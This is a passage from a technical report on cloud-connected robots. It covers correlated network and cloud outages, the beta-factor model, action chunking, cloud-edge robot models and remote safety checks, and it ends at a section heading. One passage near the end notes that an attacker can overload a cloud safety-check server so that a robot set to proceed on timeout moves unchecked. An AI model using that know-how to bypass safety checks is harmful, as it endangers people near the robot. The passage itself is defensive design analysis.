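| Copenhagen city centre, two satellite networks | delay over 500 ms | 2.2% | 2% |
| Copenhagen suburbs, two satellite networks | delay over 500 ms | 0.09% | 0.6% |
| Forest near Copenhagen, two satellite networks | delay over 500 ms | 28% | 40% |

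In some places, multiplying the two networks' individual failure rates roughly predicts how often they fail together, but in others the estimate is badly wrong. In the suburbs, the two satellite networks failed together more than six times as often as expected. On the Danish country road, very long delays coincided far less often than expected, even though the operators shared sites. The Danish result is encouraging, but it comes from a single route.

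Geography can make links fail together even if neither affects the other. Suppose each of two links fails 20 per cent of the time on one half of a route, where hills block the signal, and never on the other half. Each link then fails 10 per cent of the time on average, and multiplying these averages gives 1 per cent for both failing at once. The correct figure is 2 per cent, because links that fail independently in the hills are both down 4 per cent of the time there. An average over the whole route also doesn't show that all these failures happen in the hills. An operator therefore needs measurements of both links at the same places, not a separate coverage figure for each.

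### Sending everything twice, or switching

A robot with two links could use one and switch to the other when the first gets worse, which would use less data than sending everything over both. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues compared these methods by replaying their recordings from the Danish road.

| Method | P99 delay to the server | Extra data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Better operator only | 1,952 ms | none |
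| Weaker operator only | 10 s or more | none |
| Switching when delay rises | about 1,100 ms | none |
| Sending everything twice | 185 ms | 100% |
| Sending twice only when the main link looks weak or slow | 191 ms | 23% |

Switching helps much less than duplication, because the robot must first detect the problem and then rely entirely on the other link, which may be no better. Duplicating only when the main link shows signs of trouble works almost as well as constant duplication and sends less than a quarter of the extra data. These results are calculated from recorded delays, so a live system might react somewhat more slowly.

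Splitting the data between the two links does not work well either. It halves the load on each link, but half the packets still travel over the weaker operator's network, and the P99 delay reached the ten-second limit of the measurement.

Halving the data rate to 2 megabits per second cut the share of packets delayed by more than 150 milliseconds on both operators' networks at once from 1.6 per cent to 0.004 per cent. A phone or modem far from a mast already transmits at full power, so it has no spare power for a higher data rate. A robot could send less video where the signal is poor, but it might then miss objects, as in the mapping test by Pohland and colleagues.

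A second link also adds no capacity if both links carry the same data. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) studied remote driving in Minneapolis. A vehicle with four cameras and a lidar (a laser distance sensor) would need to upload 309 megabits per second, but T-Mobile's network averaged 78. A single camera needs only 8, which is feasible most of the time, but Fezeu and colleagues still consider the rare long delays a safety concern. Handovers, in which the network passes a moving vehicle from one base station to the next, increased the delay of camera and lidar images by up to 85 per cent. Using several network operators reduced the long delays but did not eliminate them.

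### A satellite as the second link

A satellite link is an obvious addition to a mobile connection because it does not depend on nearby masts, but it is a poor replacement for one in a city. In central Copenhagen, Starlink missed a 500-millisecond limit for 12 per cent of the data sent to the vehicle and more than 15 per cent of the data sent from it. Each mobile operator missed the limit less than 0.01 per cent of the time. Many of the satellite outages began when the vehicle turned at a junction and buildings blocked its view of the satellite. After one turn, OneWeb was unavailable for more than 20 seconds, while Starlink dropped out for about a second at a time.

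Combining a mobile operator with Starlink helped most in the forest, where each mobile operator had only one base station within two kilometres. For data sent from the vehicle, the better operator missed the 500-millisecond limit 4 per cent of the time and Starlink missed it 49 per cent of the time. Together they missed it less than 1 per cent of the time, with a P99 delay of 423 milliseconds. The two mobile operators together did not achieve this. A link that misses the limit half the time can therefore be a better backup than a second mobile operator if it fails at different times from the first operator. Ramírez-Arroyo and colleagues calculated these results from simultaneous recordings of the separate links.

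A clear view of the sky does not prevent every outage. *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (2026) attributes only 23 per cent of the outages on a moving vehicle to obstructions. In 45 per cent, the antenna was searching for a satellite, and in 27 per cent it received no satellite signal. *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025) concludes that Starlink can serve moving vehicles if the application tolerates occasional outages.

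### When a whole region loses its mobile networks

Drive tests rarely capture nationwide failures. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. Madory (2025), in *Lunes Sin Luz*, measured a fall in internet traffic of 68 per cent in Spain and 74 per cent in Portugal. Mobile masts went down almost in step with the power grid, according to an analyst quoted in Communications Daily's *Iberian Power Outage Shows How Interconnected Networks Are* (2025). The blackout disrupted all the operators' networks. TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators* reported that the share of mobile users in Spain with a consistent connection fell from over 90 per cent to 40 per cent by mid-afternoon as backup batteries ran out.

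The Iberian blackout did not affect all mobile operators equally. Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* (2025) reports that the Portuguese operator MEO, which had invested in batteries, kept large parts of its network running, while another operator left more than 90 per cent of its subscribers without service for over a day. For a company choosing a second operator for its robots, backup power at the masts may matter as much as coverage.

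The region's routers and data centres largely kept working on generators and batteries, according to the Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out*. A robot in Madrid could have been unable to reach its replicas even though several were still running, and a second mobile operator might not have helped.

Starlink did better. Traffic through its Madrid facility stopped more than five hours after the blackout began, but the company moved its Spanish customers to facilities in London and Milan. Madory found that they stayed online as long as their dishes had power, and a robot with its own battery would have had that power.

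Operators can also go down together without a power cut. On 20 May 2025, users of all the major Spanish operators lost service, according to IEEE ComSoc's *España hit with major telecom blackout after power outage April 28th*, which attributes the outage to an upgrade of Telefónica's network. If that is correct, a fault in one company's network also affected its competitors' customers.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that redundant networks cannot guarantee a connection for remotely driven vehicles, because the manufacturer controls neither the masts nor the load on them. A satellite link removes the dependence on local masts, but not every robot can carry the antenna. In the Copenhagen tests, the Starlink dish measured 51 by 30 centimetres and the OneWeb antenna about 90 by 90. A warehouse robot would have to reach a dish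 on the roof through the building's Wi-Fi, so it would lose the satellite connection too if the Wi-Fi failed.

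## Cloud outages that take down replicas together

In 2020, an Amazon outage affected the apps of iRobot, the maker of Roomba robot vacuums. Chen and colleagues mention the outage as a reason to run replicas in several places. But their estimate of how rarely all the replicas are down at once holds only if the servers fail independently.

Cloud providers divide their service into regions, and each region into zones with their own power and cooling, so that a fire or a power cut should stop only one zone. Their own reports on large outages show how faults can still spread across these divisions.

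### Amazon, October 2025: a missing address

Programs find a server by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. On the night of 19 October 2025, in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, DNS stopped returning any address for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services need.

Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a conflict between redundant copies of a program. Three copies, each in a different zone, update the database's addresses so that updates continue if one copy fails, but this redundancy also made it possible for one copy to overwrite another's work. That night, one copy fell far behind. A second copy installed a newer list of addresses and began deleting outdated lists. The slow copy then replaced the new list with its old one, because it had checked only at the start whether its list was current.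 The second copy deleted the old list, which removed every address for the database, and engineers had to repair the record by hand.

The DynamoDB database was reachable again in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted 14 and a half hours. Amazon's system for starting new servers depends on DynamoDB. When the database returned, this system had to re-register so many physical machines that it became overloaded. A backlog of network settings followed, and then automatic health checks took working equipment out of service.

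Servers that were already running stayed healthy. A robot connected directly to them would have kept receiving answers, even with both replicas in Northern Virginia. But FogROS2-FT relies on replacing lost servers, and for almost 11 hours most new servers there either failed to start or had no working network connection. If spot servers shut down at random, after 15 hours on average, each replica would have had a 51 per cent chance of shutting down during those 11 hours, and the robot would have had a 26 per cent chance of losing both. A replica in another region, or a replacement started there, would have kept the service running.

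For about an hour and a half, some customers also could not sign in to Amazon's management website for regions outside Northern Virginia. An operator who needed that website to move a service elsewhere might have had to wait.

### Google Cloud, June 2025: one policy in every region

Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025 disrupted services in all its regions for several hours. It began in Service Control, a program that checks whether a customer's request is within permitted limits. Each region has its own copy of the program and its own policy database.

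According to a copy of Google's report published by the software company Ventrata, Google added a feature to Service Control on 29 May, one region at a time, so that any fault would first appear in a single region. But the faulty code ran only with a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed during the release, so the gradual release did not reveal the fault. On 12 June, according to Google's account quoted by Willison (2025), a policy with blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blanks, so it crashed and restarted repeatedly in every region.

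As in Amazon's case, the failure did not directly affect servers already running, according to BTW Media. Replicas at Google could therefore have kept answering a robot, but an operator could not have counted on starting a new replica in any Google region. A replica with another provider would have solved this problem, but TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that the fault also affected some services of Cloudflare, a separate company.

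### Cloudflare, November 2025: a list that was too long

Cloudflare runs a content network, a worldwide group of servers that receive requests on behalf of other companies, filter out attacks and pass the rest on. Many services hosted on different clouds use it. On 18 November 2025 the network had what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019.

Cloudflare's software uses a list of about 60 traits to tell people from automated programs. The company rebuilds the list every few minutes and sends it to all its machines. A change to database permissions caused duplicate entries, and the list grew beyond the software's limit of 200 traits. The software then failed across the network. At first the network repeatedly recovered and failed again, because only some of the database's machines had the new permissions. This pattern led the engineers to suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing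 again after 3 hours and 10 minutes, and all systems worked normally after almost six hours.

A robot that reached its replicas through Cloudflare would have lost contact with all of them during its outage, even if one was running normally at Amazon and another at Google. FogROS2-FT's proxies can connect directly, so a robot using it does not need a content network. Weeks before the Cloudflare outage, a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft's content network, Azure Front Door, worldwide for nearly nine hours (InfoQ, 2025).

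Some Cloudflare customers received wrong results instead of errors. Their traffic went through an older version of the software, which gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used this score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

### Google's London data centre, October 2026: two identical controllers

On 20 October 2026, an underground cable fault cut the power to a Google data centre in London, and its generators failed to start. According to Google Cloud (2026), the site had two power feeds, but engineers had opened a switch to disconnect the second for repairs. Two controllers, one a backup for the other, were supposed to detect a power cut and start the generators. Both ran the same program and read the same sensors. The second feed's sensors were on the supply side of the open switch, where there was still voltage, so neither controller started the generators.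 The batteries ran out within about seven minutes.

The outage lasted just over six hours. The other two zones in the London region kept their power, but so many customers moved work there at once that some could not get servers. A robot with replicas in two London zones could have kept running on one, but might have had to replace the other with a server in another region. The controllers are an example of replication that fails because both copies have the same error.

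### What replicas can share

Replicas on different clouds can still depend on the same service, file or program. The operator can remove many of these shared dependencies, but the resulting system is usually more expensive or less convenient.

| Shared part | What happens when it fails | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The robot cannot find servers that are still running | Store the servers' addresses on board |
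| Login service | Open connections may continue, but new ones fail | Use separate login services |
| Content network | The robot loses every replica behind it | Keep a direct route to one replica |
| FogROS2-FT's directory server | Current connections continue, but a replacement cannot find the robot | Run a second directory elsewhere |
| Software release | Every replica has the same error | Keep one replica on the previous release |
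| Security certificate | The robot rejects every replica from the same moment | Use certificates with different expiry dates |

A security certificate is a file that proves a server's identity until a fixed date. If all the replicas use the same certificate and nobody renews it, the replicas all become unusable at the same moment, even if different companies host them. The expiry date is known in advance, so the operator can test for this failure by setting a robot's clock forward.

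The replicas share a directory server. FogROS2-FT can lose it without interrupting a task, but if it stays down for a day, both spot servers may shut down in the meantime, and their replacements will have no way to connect. FogROS2-FT also rents servers from every provider through the same program, SkyPilot, so an error in SkyPilot could prevent replacements on all the clouds at once.

Releasing software in stages helps only if the fault appears before the last stage. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's office software, Microsoft 365, failed for nearly 24 hours. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the outage affected users in 74 countries and territories, and that safeguards meant to contain regional problems had failed. The cause was a bug introduced in July by a fix to Microsoft's gateway servers. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and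 Teams Routing Shift* (2026), the fix caused no trouble for more than three months, until Microsoft changed the routing of its Teams service and lost some server capacity. Keeping one replica on the old release for a week would not have revealed such a bug.

Staged updates can also fail. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an incident in which paused updates resumed on many network gateways at once. Microsoft now plans to update a backup gateway only after the first one has fully recovered its settings.

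### The beta-factor model

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other safety-critical equipment often use the beta-factor model to estimate the effect of common-cause failures. The model divides each component's failures into two groups. A fraction β (beta) disables all the components at once, and the rest occur independently. If each of N replicas is down for a share u of the time, the share of time in which all are down is approximately

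βu + ((1 − β)u)ᴺ

The first term is the shared downtime, and the second is the chance that separate failures coincide. The shared downtime corresponds to the shared fault c in the calculation for network links, but here it is a fraction of each service's own downtime.

Take two services that are each down 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If they fail independently, both are down 0.000001 per cent of the time, about a third of a second a year. If 5 per cent of the downtime is shared, β is 0.05 and the calculation is

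0.05 × 0.0001 + (0.95 × 0.0001)² = 0.000005009

Both services are then down together 0.0005 per cent of the time, or 2.6 minutes a year. That is about 500 times as long as if they failed independently, and nearly all of it comes from outages they share.

The table shows the total time per year that all replicas are down at once, for these services and for the spot servers from the earlier example, each of which is down 2.2 per cent of the time.

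| Replicas | 0.01% services, independent | 0.01% services, 5% shared | Spot servers, independent | Spot servers, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 minutes | 53 minutes | 191 hours | 191 hours |
| 2 | 0.3 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 4.1 hours | 13 hours |
| 3 | almost none | 2.6 minutes | 5 minutes | 9.6 hours |

With β at 5 per cent, replication can reduce downtime by a factor of 20 at most, however many replicas the operator adds. A third replica gives no useful reduction for the more reliable services and only a small one for the spot servers. Making the replicas more different is more effective. Reducing the shared fraction from 5 to 1 per cent for the two reliable services would cut their joint downtime from 2.6 minutes a year to 32 seconds.

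The 5 per cent is only an example. The real value depends on which replicas the operator combines, and it is close to 100 per cent for two servers behind the same failing content network. Cloudflare reports no other outage in more than six years that stopped most of its core traffic. A main outage of 190 minutes in six years is roughly 0.006 per cent of the time, about 12 times the joint downtime in the 5 per cent example. A company could pay two cloud providers and lose most of the benefit if all its robots connect through one network. This estimate rests on a single outage, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

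### What a second provider adds

A second region with the same provider is enough for many outages. It would have protected against the power failure in London and the shortage of new servers in Northern Virginia. It would also have helped on 23 July 2026, when a maintenance error removed the network routes to Microsoft's West US region, according to Petri's *West US Azure Outage Was Caused By Network Maintenance Error*. Customers could not reach the region at all, so replicas still running there would have been useless to a robot outside it.

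A second provider is worth its extra cost mainly when a fault affects all of one provider's regions, as one did at Google in June 2025. A second provider does not help if only one vendor offers the model the robot needs. In February 2026, a change to a safety filter caused errors in all of Google's Gemini models for almost two hours.

A second provider in the same city may add less protection than a distant region of the first. On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in Britain passed 40 degrees, cooling systems failed at both Google's and Oracle's London sites, according to the trade publication DCD. Google Cloud then made the outage worse by mistakenly directing internal traffic away from all three London zones instead of one. Regions in different countries can also fail together. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes how drone strikes in March 2026, during a single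 war, knocked out power at Amazon data centres in both the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A distant region also responds more slowly, as the FogROS2 tests showed.

Other evidence suggests that providers usually fail separately. The outages at Amazon, Azure Front Door and Cloudflare in October and November 2025 happened within about a month, but on different days. Kerravala lists six large outages between 12 and 17 November 2026, including those at Microsoft, Apple and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and finds no sign that any of them were related. These cases suggest that β is lower between providers than within one, but they are too few, and too skewed towards famous failures, to estimate its value.

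Published availability figures don't show how often two services fail together, because each figure covers only one service. To measure this, an operator would need to record, over several years, when the robot could reach each replica. Until then, the operator can at least test for parts the replicas share by blocking name lookup, login and the directory server one at a time, then shutting down a replica to see whether a replacement can still connect.

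## Robot AI models in the cloud with a smaller controller on board

A robot can stand still while it waits for a grasp planner's result, but a vision-language-action model controls the movement itself, so the robot needs new output for as long as it moves. The robot sends camera images, its joint positions and an instruction, and the model returns a short series of movements. *SmolVLA* (2025) divides the work between a "robot client", which carries out the movements, and a "policy server", which can be a remote computer. How long the client can keep moving without the server depends on how many movements it has already received.

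### Action chunks

Researchers call such a series of movements an action chunk. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) used chunks of 50 actions lasting 20 milliseconds each, so each chunk covers the second after the camera took the image that the model worked from. If the chunk arrives 300 milliseconds after the image, its first 15 actions are out of date and the other 35 last 0.7 seconds. If no further chunk arrives, the robot runs out of movements one second after that image.

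The simplest method is to carry out 25 actions, then stop and wait for the next chunk. In tests by Black and colleagues, the model took 76 milliseconds and the local network 10 to 20, so the arm moved for half a second and then stood still for about 0.09 seconds. With 200 milliseconds of added delay, the pause grew to about 0.29 seconds. Such pauses slow the work and make the arm move differently from the motion in the model's training data.

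A robot can avoid the pauses by requesting the next chunk while it is still moving, but the new chunk may conflict with the old one. For example, the old chunk may take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it. Switching between them jerks the arm, and averaging them can steer it into the obstacle.

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk continue the old one. The robot uses its longest recent delay to estimate how many actions it will carry out before the new chunk arrives. The model keeps those actions fixed. It may change the remaining old actions, the later ones more freely, and it adds new ones at the end.

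The method has a limit that follows from the length of the chunk. Suppose a chunk has H actions, the robot carries out s of them before it sends the next request, and the answer takes d steps. The remaining H − s actions must last until the answer arrives, so H − s ≥ d. The robot also cannot send a request before the previous answer has arrived, so s ≥ d. Together these give

d ≤ H/2

For a chunk of 50 actions lasting 20 milliseconds each, the longest tolerable delay is 25 steps, or half a second. In the FogROS2-PLR test, the car with two mobile operators had a mean latency of 289 milliseconds, well within this limit, but its P99 latency of 1,303 milliseconds was longer than the whole one-second chunk.

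Real-time chunking works well within the limit. Black and colleagues ran 480 trials on six tasks for two-armed robots, including folding shirts, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. They added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds to simulate the lag from a larger model or a distant server. Real-time chunking worked as fast and as well with the added delay as without it, while the stop-and-wait method slowed steadily as the delay grew. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the arms swing so strongly that the robot's protective stop shut them down.

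A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly, a distinction that *FASTER* (2026) finds earlier work often overlooked. In tests by Black and colleagues, an answer took about 16 steps with 200 milliseconds of added delay. If the robot also sends a request every 16 steps, something that happens just after one image doesn't appear until the next image, 16 steps later, and doesn't affect the movement for another 16 steps. The arm therefore moves smoothly for 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds, based on an outdated view. A person's hand moving at one metre per second would travel 64 centimetres in that time.

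*RAVEL* (2026) shortens the reaction time by revising queued actions before the robot executes them. But neither method generates new actions when the server stops responding, so the developer needs a rule for what the robot does when it reaches the end of a chunk. An arm that follows position commands can hold its last position. A force-controlled robot has no equally simple option, because it needs continual corrections even to stay in place.

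### Cars that keep their own answer ready

A car at speed cannot hold its position. In *Leveraging Cloud Computing to Make Autonomous Vehicles Safer*, Schafhalter, Kalra and colleagues (2023) proposed that the car compute every result itself and use the cloud only to improve on it. For each camera image, the car starts its own object detector, sends the image to a more accurate detector in the cloud and sets a timer. If the cloud's answer arrives before the timer runs out, the car uses it. Otherwise the car uses its own answer and discards the late one.

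One large detector took 1,530 milliseconds to run on Nvidia's Orin, a computer for cars, and 181 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, so the cloud is faster if the network adds less than about 1,350 milliseconds. On a drive through San Francisco with a 5G connection, the median round trip took 68 milliseconds, but one in ten took more than 336 milliseconds and one in a hundred took more than 3,027.

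Schafhalter and colleagues simulated a car approaching a motorcycle stopped in a traffic jam. At 22 metres per second, the car needed the more accurate cloud detector to avoid a collision. At 18 metres per second with a three-second cloud response, a car relying only on the cloud did worse than one relying only on its own computer. It would have travelled 54 metres before the answer arrived.

Their conclusion that this use of the cloud "strictly improves safety" is too strong for two reasons. First, while a cloud request is open, the car holds back its own finished answer until the deadline. Their smallest detector took about 300 milliseconds on the car's computer. With a 500-millisecond deadline and no reply from the cloud, the car would wait another 200 milliseconds and travel 3.6 metres at 18 metres per second. Second, the cloud's answer takes priority because its model is more accurate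 on average, so a wrong cloud answer can replace a correct one from the car.

The cloud can also avoid the deadline by preparing plans in advance. In another simulation, a pedestrian stepped into the road ten metres ahead. The car's own planner needed 500 milliseconds to respond, which was too slow. When the car had already stored a plan that the cloud had prepared for this unlikely case, it responded in 400 milliseconds and swerved in time. If somebody has foreseen the emergency, a stored plan still works when the connection breaks just beforehand.

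The 2023 work measured the delay of small messages and left out the time needed to upload full images. Schafhalter, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *TURBO*, added it. If a model has to answer within a deadline D, and computing takes time c, the network round trip takes r and the input has size S, the minimum upload speed is

b = S / (D − c − r)

One mid-sized detector needs an input of 25.2 megabits. Preparing the image on the car and running the model in the cloud together take 55 milliseconds. If the deadline is 150 milliseconds and the network round trip takes 20, 75 milliseconds remain for the upload, so a single camera needs 336 megabits per second. The 5G network in the Minneapolis measurements averaged 78 megabits per second.

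The 2023 method improved accuracy by less than 2 per cent when upload time was included. TURBO compresses the images, chooses among several cloud models and gives the available bandwidth to the cameras that benefit most. In simulation, it raised average accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points over the car's own models. Accuracy here means how well the models detected objects and predicted their movement; it does not include crash rates.

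Schafhalter and colleagues also tested the system for two hours in a car with three cameras. A person drove while the system only observed. The connection was worse than they had expected, with upload speeds as low as 0.8 megabits per second, and they suspect their antenna was the cause. Even in a five-minute period of good reception, only 88 per cent of requests succeeded, and accuracy rose by 4.1 points. Whenever the cloud's results were late, the system used the car's own. They estimate that the connection and the cloud processor cost $5.27 an hour.

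### CloudEdgeVLA: old advice, current images

A robot that cannot hold a complete vision-language-action model can still run part of one. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* describes CloudEdgeVLA, a system that runs a model with seven billion parameters in the cloud. The model summarises the task, such as which object to pick up and where to put it, as a list of numbers and sends this to a small network near the robot. The small network combines the latest summary with the current camera image to calculate the movements. It never waits for the cloud and reuses the old summary if no new one has arrived.

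The training makes old summaries useful. The developers take a current image and an older one from the same recording, up to 20 steps apart, and have the cloud model summarise both. The small network must then produce the correct current movement from either summary, together with the current image. The training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors:

L = (1 − λ) L_fresh + λ L_stale

Here L_fresh is the error with the new summary, L_stale is the error with the old one, and λ sets their relative weight. An object's exact position soon goes out of date, so it is of little use in an old summary. Training therefore favours summaries that describe the goal of the task, which usually stays the same.

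The developers tested the system on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They compared it with OpenVLA-OFT, the model it builds on, and with *VLASH* (2025), which calculates where the arm will be when the movements begin. The delay varied randomly from one step to the maximum shown. The table gives the average success rate over the four groups of tasks.

| Longest delay | OpenVLA-OFT | VLASH | CloudEdgeVLA |
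|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 10 steps | 12% | 56% | 91% |
| 20 steps | 1% | 13% | 88% |
| 40 steps | 0% | 2% | 73% |

CloudEdgeVLA scores about one percentage point lower when there is no delay and much higher when there is. Half of the delays in the 40-step test were no longer than those in its training, so the 73 per cent combines results for delays within the training range and longer ones.

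CloudEdgeVLA benefits from both the current image and training on old summaries. On one group of tasks with delays of up to ten steps, the full system succeeded 94.2 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent without the current image and 84.6 per cent with the image but without that training. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 3.6 per cent of the time. A much larger image network near the robot added only 0.6 points, which is encouraging for robots with weak computers.

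In a small physical test, a Franka arm put a toy bear into a box. In half of the trials, someone moved the target by up to 10 centimetres while the arm was reaching. With one second of added round-trip delay, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in eight of ten trials with a fixed target and seven of ten with a moving one, while VLASH failed all twenty. The small network ran on a workstation with a powerful desktop graphics card, so the test does not show that it would be fast enough on a mobile robot's own computer.

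Long disconnections remain a problem. A robot that works from action chunks runs out of movements after a second, but CloudEdgeVLA can keep producing them from the same old summary indefinitely. The small network receives no information about the summary's age, so it works the same way whether the server is slow or dead. If the task changes or is cancelled in the meantime, the robot continues with the old one. The developers write that a real system still needs timestamps and a local fallback for long disconnections. An on-board watchdog could use the timestamps to stop the arm when the summary is too old.

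### Choosing where to ask

A robot that can predict where it will lose its connection can request its next instruction before it gets there. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* tests this with a simulated wheeled robot. A cloud model sends it one waypoint at a time, five to six metres ahead, and the robot's onboard software steers it there and avoids collisions. To keep moving, the robot needs the next waypoint before it reaches the current one.

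The robot has a map of the Wi-Fi signal strength in the building. It first estimates how long the next request will take:

T = upload time + download time + expected computing time + safety margin

The margin grows when recent computing times have been hard to predict. The robot then looks for a place on its way with enough signal to send the request, and checks that about T seconds later it will pass another place with enough signal to receive the answer. It chooses the suitable place that adds the least travel.

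The choice of place matters because each request includes a 5-megabyte image. By the simulation's formulas, uploading the image takes about 8.6 seconds at the weakest signal the robot accepts, but about a tenth of a second at the typical signal strength of the places it chose.

The robot reached its destination in 94.5 per cent of runs with waypoints five metres apart and in all runs with longer spacing. Without the choice of place, it succeeded in 65.5 to 90.9 per cent of runs. A robot that stopped at each waypoint before asking for the next one succeeded in fewer than half of its runs, because the signal at some waypoints was too weak to send anything. Avoiding weak-signal areas altogether gave even worse results. With the strictest signal requirement and five-metre spacing, no run succeeded, mostly because the robot could not find a permitted route to its next waypoint.

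These results are a best case. The robot planned with the same unchanging map that determined the simulated signal, whereas people, doors and other users change a real Wi-Fi network from minute to minute. The robot also moved at only 0.22 metres per second. If it travels at speed v, waypoints are a distance W apart and a request takes time T, it can travel at most

W − vT

before it has to send the next request, leaving aside detours and safety margins. With five-metre spacing and a six-second computing time, this is 3.7 metres for the simulated robot. At 1.5 metres per second it is minus 4 metres, so the robot would reach its waypoint long before the answer, however good the signal.

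When no answer comes, the robot stops at its waypoint and keeps trying. This is reasonable for a slow indoor robot that avoids collisions by itself. The paper leaves for future work the case where the robot cannot find a suitable place to send a request.

### Models that run entirely on the robot

The alternative is to do without the cloud model. Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model used a large network in the cloud and a small one on the robot that produced the movements. In June 2025 the company released Gemini Robotics On-Device, which runs entirely on the robot. It said the new model suited places with a poor connection or none, but still recommended the larger one to developers who wanted the best results.

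TURBO gives more precise figures for how much accuracy driving models lose on a smaller computer. The most accurate detector took about 2.4 seconds per image on the car's computer and about 0.12 seconds in the cloud. To meet the 0.15-second deadline, the car had to use one of the smallest models in the same family. In one street scene, the small model found two nearby vehicles but missed a roadside pedestrian that the large model found. The car's model scored 0.22 at predicting where other road users would go, and the cloud's scored 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1.

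An on-board model also takes time to compute and produces movements in chunks. But its delay does not depend on the signal or on other customers' use of a server, so the developer can measure it in advance. A less capable model can be enough for the fallback, because putting down an object and stopping is easier than finishing the task.

### General language models as robot controllers

The gap in ability may be growing, because some of the best robot controllers are now general language models that are far too large to run on board. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which such models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, kept only its own notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. Success in this test does not by itself show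 how well a model would cope with network delay, because a simulator can pause while the model computes its next action.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second among all robot controllers, ahead of every model designed for robots, but notes that robots are still slow. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) had to adjust the setup for delay when GPT-6 Astra controlled a real two-armed robot. The model then succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at a difficult object-selection task, at about $5 per attempt, compared with 30 per cent for conventional control software.

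In July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. This arrangement suits a poor connection, because the controller can run on board and the language model can take seconds to choose the next step.

### When one vendor controls every copy

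An operator that has a model's files can run replicas on any cloud. With a proprietary model such as GPT-6 Astra, it can only send requests to servers that the vendor or its partners run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists three ways to reach the model: OpenAI's own service, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock. A robot that can use all three is better protected against a provider outage, but it would have no other copy of the model if OpenAI withdrew it or shipped a faulty version to all three.

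A backup model from a second vendor is not a replica of the first and can behave differently. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports a simulated test in which four language models controlled robots through the same software. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28 per cent overall and GPT-6 Astra 75.99, but Claude was better at spatial understanding and handling objects, while Astra was better at following instructions and coping with disturbances. Noisy or partly blocked camera images lowered the score of a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, almost four times as much as Claude's. An operator that tested its robot only with Claude would not know how it behaves with Sol when the camera lens is dirty.

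A substitute model may also lack a record of what the robot has already done. In the same test, Astra put a block into a box in all four arrangements with a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without one. In both failures, it picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful movement. If the record is only on the first vendor's server, the second vendor's model has to start without it. The robot should therefore keep the record on board and send it with each request, which also makes the service stateless.

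Using whichever model answers first, as FogROS2-FT does with its replicas, would be risky here because the robot could switch between two incompatible plans with every chunk of actions. Even two copies of one model can disagree, because many of these models generate each chunk from random numbers. Real-time chunking partly solves this, because each request can include the rest of the old chunk, which any copy can continue. A general language model from another vendor has no built-in way to do this. It is safer to switch to the second vendor only after the robot has stopped, and to stay with it until the task is finished.

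### Safety checks on a remote server

A developer may also put a safety check in the cloud. For example, a second model could examine each action chunk and the latest camera image, and approve the movement only if nobody is in the way. If the result does not arrive in time, the robot must either move without approval or stop.

Suppose the robot requests a check every half second and 1 per cent of the checks time out. That makes 7,200 checks and 72 timeouts an hour. If the robot halts at each timeout, it stops more than once a minute on average. If it proceeds instead, it moves without a check for 36 seconds an hour, and throughout any outage. Frequent unnecessary stops put pressure on the operator to allow a longer timeout or let the robot proceed.

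If the access link fails, the damage is limited, because the robot loses the controlling model along with the check and soon runs out of movements to carry out. It is more dangerous if only the check fails, because new movements keep arriving and nothing examines them. An attacker can cause this by overloading or blocking the checking server. If the robot's rule is to proceed when the check doesn't respond, the attacker can bypass the check without having to deceive it.

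An approval can also arrive too late to be valid, because a person may have stepped in front of the arm in the meantime. The robot should therefore reject any approval older than a set limit, as the car in the 2023 study discards late detections.

Whether a robot can safely continue without the cloud depends on what remains on board. The car can continue because its own detector covers the same types of obstacle, though less accurately. A robot that relies on the remote check alone to detect people must be stopped by its on-board watchdog. If stopping is dangerous, as it is for a drone, a fallback controller must take over instead.

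Remote checks are better suited to decisions that the robot makes before it moves. Given an instruction such as "clear the table", a cloud model can check whether a glass of medicine on the table should stay there. If the answer takes ten seconds or never comes, the robot has not started moving, so the only loss is time.

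## The Wuhan robotaxi stoppage of March 2026 and the rules on lost connections

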